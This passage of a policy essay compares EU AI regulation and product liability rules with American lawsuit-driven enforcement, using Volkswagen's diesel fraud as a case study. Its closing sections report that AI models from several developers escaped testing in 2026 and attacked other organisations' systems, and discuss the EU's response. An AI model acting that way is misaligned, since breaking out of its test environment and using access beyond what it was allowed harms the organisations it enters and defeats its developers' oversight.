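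Paying victims would be harder for AI than for vaccines. Vaccine injuries are rare, separate and fairly predictable, so a small tax can cover them. A single $10 billion loss from AI would exceed everything the vaccine programme has paid since 1988. Congress also has less reason to accept that burden to protect AI developers, because they are not abandoning their market as vaccine makers did. For now, SB 813's final wording is a better model, because it allows a good audit to help a careful developer in court without preventing a victim from showing what the auditor missed.

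## Europe's rules and America's lawsuits compared

The European Union governs AI mainly through ex ante regulation. The United States relies more on lawsuits, as the title of Lima's *How US Liability Law Is Becoming The Primary Regulator Of AI* (2026) suggests. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because several American states now have AI safety laws and the EU is making it easier to sue software companies.

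### How the EU AI Act works

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The examples below come from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments.

| Level of risk | Examples | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, apps that create fake nude images | Banned |
| High | Recruitment, loans, transport | Safety checks before sale |
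| Limited | Chatbots | Users must know they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Video games, spam filters | No new rules |

Before selling a high-risk system, a company must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most stand-alone systems, including software that screens job applicants, the company does this check itself. For some products, such as many medical devices, an independent body must take part. Most high-risk systems therefore face a much lighter review than a new drug does.

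The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. For stand-alone systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, the date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, it is now August 2, 2028. The first of these rules will apply more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed them.

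The postponement did not affect the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. All of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models pose "systemic risks" must also reduce the danger of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, but do not need permission to release them.

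The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the most that California can seek for one violation of SB 53. But the AI Office may struggle to use these powers fully. Shortly before they took effect, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

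### The new Product Liability Directive

Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they took reasonable care. In 2024 the EU replaced those rules with a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026. The new rules cover only products sold after that date. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot use the directive against a private company, though they may be able to claim compensation from the government.

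The directive settles a question that American courts have not, by treating software, including AI, as a product. It also makes defects easier to prove. Suppose an AI system that controls a boiler runs it at full power while a family is on holiday, and the house burns down. The family would have three ways to avoid explaining exactly what went wrong inside the software:

- If the boiler obviously malfunctioned during normal use, the court presumes that it was defective.
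- If the maker broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, including a rule in the AI Act, the court presumes the same.
- If the family has a plausible claim, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court again presumes a defect.

Once the family proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused the fire if fires are a typical result of such a defect. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the family may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The first resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, and the second resembles negligence per se.

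The directive covers fewer losses than American tort law. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use solely for work. If a defective product started a fire that spread to a bakery next door, the company that owned the bakery would need another legal basis for its claim. The maker can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control, unless the country has removed that defence. The defence could be important for AI models, which often fail in ways that their developers do not understand.

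### Why the EU dropped its AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for victims who had to prove carelessness. Both individuals and companies could have used it. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness caused what its AI system did.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. The legal publisher Chambers links the decision to Europe's wider worries about over-regulation after the United States turned towards deregulation. Technology companies had also argued that the AI Act and the new product rules made the proposal unnecessary.

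Axel Voss, the German politician leading the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that dropping it would create legal uncertainty and benefit large technology companies. Consumer groups also wanted stronger liability rules. Voss had a good point about businesses harmed by AI, because they cannot use the Product Liability Directive and must rely on 27 different national laws. But the proposal might not have done much to help a company in Hugging Face's position, because its disclosure rules did not cover research models outside the high-risk category.

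### Why Americans rely more on lawsuits

In *Adversarial Legalism* (2001), the political scientist Robert Kagan uses the title phrase for the American practice of making and enforcing policy largely through lawsuits controlled by the parties and their lawyers. European countries tend to leave more of this work to officials. Kagan argues that Americans want protection from harm but distrust powerful central government, so their legislators often let private people sue instead of giving an agency more power. This system lets people raise dangers that officials have ignored, but it is slow, expensive and unpredictable.

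Much of the difference comes from how people pay for lawyers. Suppose an injured person has a 40 per cent chance of winning $300,000, and each side's legal costs are $30,000. An American lawyer might take the case for a third of any award, so the client would gain $80,000 on average and risk nothing. In much of Europe, the loser pays both sides' costs and the law restricts such fees. A European would gain slightly more on average, $84,000, but would have a 60 per cent chance of losing $60,000. Someone without savings or legal insurance might not dare to sue.

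American plaintiffs can also put their case to a jury and seek punitive damages, while European judges decide nearly all civil cases and most European countries do not allow punitive damages. American discovery is broad, whereas European courts usually order disclosure of more specific evidence. An American class action for damages normally includes everyone affected unless they opt out. The EU now requires its members to let approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, but in many countries people must sign up to be included.

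Injured Europeans also have less need to sue, since public health care and sick pay cover much of their loss, while an injured American may need damages to pay a hospital bill. Europe would therefore see fewer lawsuits than the United States even if it copied American litigation rules. Americans would still lack Europe's social insurance if their country adopted the AI Act.

### Volkswagen's diesel fraud

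Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that reduced pollution during official tests. The same fraud affected owners in Europe and the United States, so the two systems can be compared unusually directly.

| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Cars affected | About 590,000 | About 8.5 million |
| Payments to owners | Usually $5,100 to $10,000, plus a repair or an offer to buy back the car | €1,350 to €6,257 in the main German group settlement, but nothing for many owners elsewhere |
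| Time from disclosure to the main settlement | 9 months | Almost 4½ years in Germany |
| Main government penalties | $4.3 billion | €1 billion in Germany |

The American penalties came to about $7,300 for each affected car in the country, compared with about €420 for each of the 2.4 million affected cars in Germany. Some German owners did better by suing individually. In 2020 Germany's highest civil court let one owner return a second-hand car bought for about €31,500 and recover about €25,600. In England and Wales, 91,000 owners shared £193 million in 2022, or about £2,100 each.

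Researchers and regulators, rather than lawsuits, uncovered the fraud. After independent researchers found high emissions on American roads, federal and Californian regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. The company confessed in September 2015, when the regulators refused to certify its next diesel models. The EU had also banned test-cheating software, and the Commission's own scientists had reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in tests. But national authorities were responsible for enforcement, and none of them exposed the fraud before the Americans did.

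American owners received more partly because they could bring a class action, but regulators also strengthened the owners' position. The Environmental Protection Agency could seek up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the first 482,000 cars it identified, and the main settlement resolved the government's claims along with the owners'. The Volkswagen case is therefore better evidence for combining the two tools than for relying on liability alone. It also shows that deterrence has limits, since Volkswagen cheated in the United States despite the risk of lawsuits and fines.

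### Europe's response to the escapes of 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that it sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the office documents about their models' attacks on other organisations. The office considered the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By then, Google had disclosed that one of its Gemini models had also entered three companies' systems during a test.

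*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of the two companies in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing their replies. It also wants to know whether the attacks affected any organisations based in the EU.

The companies may argue that the AI Act does not apply. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Act does cover "testing in real-world conditions", but this means planned trials outside a laboratory, not tests that escape by accident. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On that view, a developer could break the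 law by failing to assess the risks of its internal research.

Legal experts disagree about how far the Act reaches. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that it may cover models a company never releases. This matters in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI found that an internal research model had played the broadest confirmed role. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus about models still in testing, because the Act is "product legislation" built around placing things on the market.

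Even if the Commission wins this argument, its power to restrict sales would do little about a model that nobody can buy. The Commission could instead fine the developer or require better precautions. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested that these might include limits on internet access until the developer had fixed the safety problems.

American negligence law has no similar exemption for research, so Hugging Face could sue OpenAI whether or not the model was on the market. The senators who proposed new liability for developers in response to the escapes would still need Congress to pass their bill, whereas the Commission could demand answers under existing law.

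### What the comparison can show

The Volkswagen case suggests that banning a practice does little good if nobody enforces the ban. It cannot show whether the AI Act will prevent more harm than American lawsuits. The Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models for only four months, and courts have not yet applied the new product liability rules.

Comparing accident rates would not settle the question either. In 2023 about 12 in every 100,000 Americans died on the roads, compared with fewer than 5 in the EU, although suing is easier in the US. But Americans also drive more, often in larger vehicles, and have different traffic laws.

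One way to reduce this problem is to study the same company in different countries. Kagan and Lee Axelrad did this in *Regulatory Encounters* (2000), a collection of ten case studies. They found that American law was generally more adversarial and cost companies more, often without clearly protecting the public better. This method would be harder to use for frontier AI, because developers release largely the same models in Europe and the United States. If the AI Office made OpenAI isolate its tests properly, Americans would be safer too, and a comparison would show no difference.
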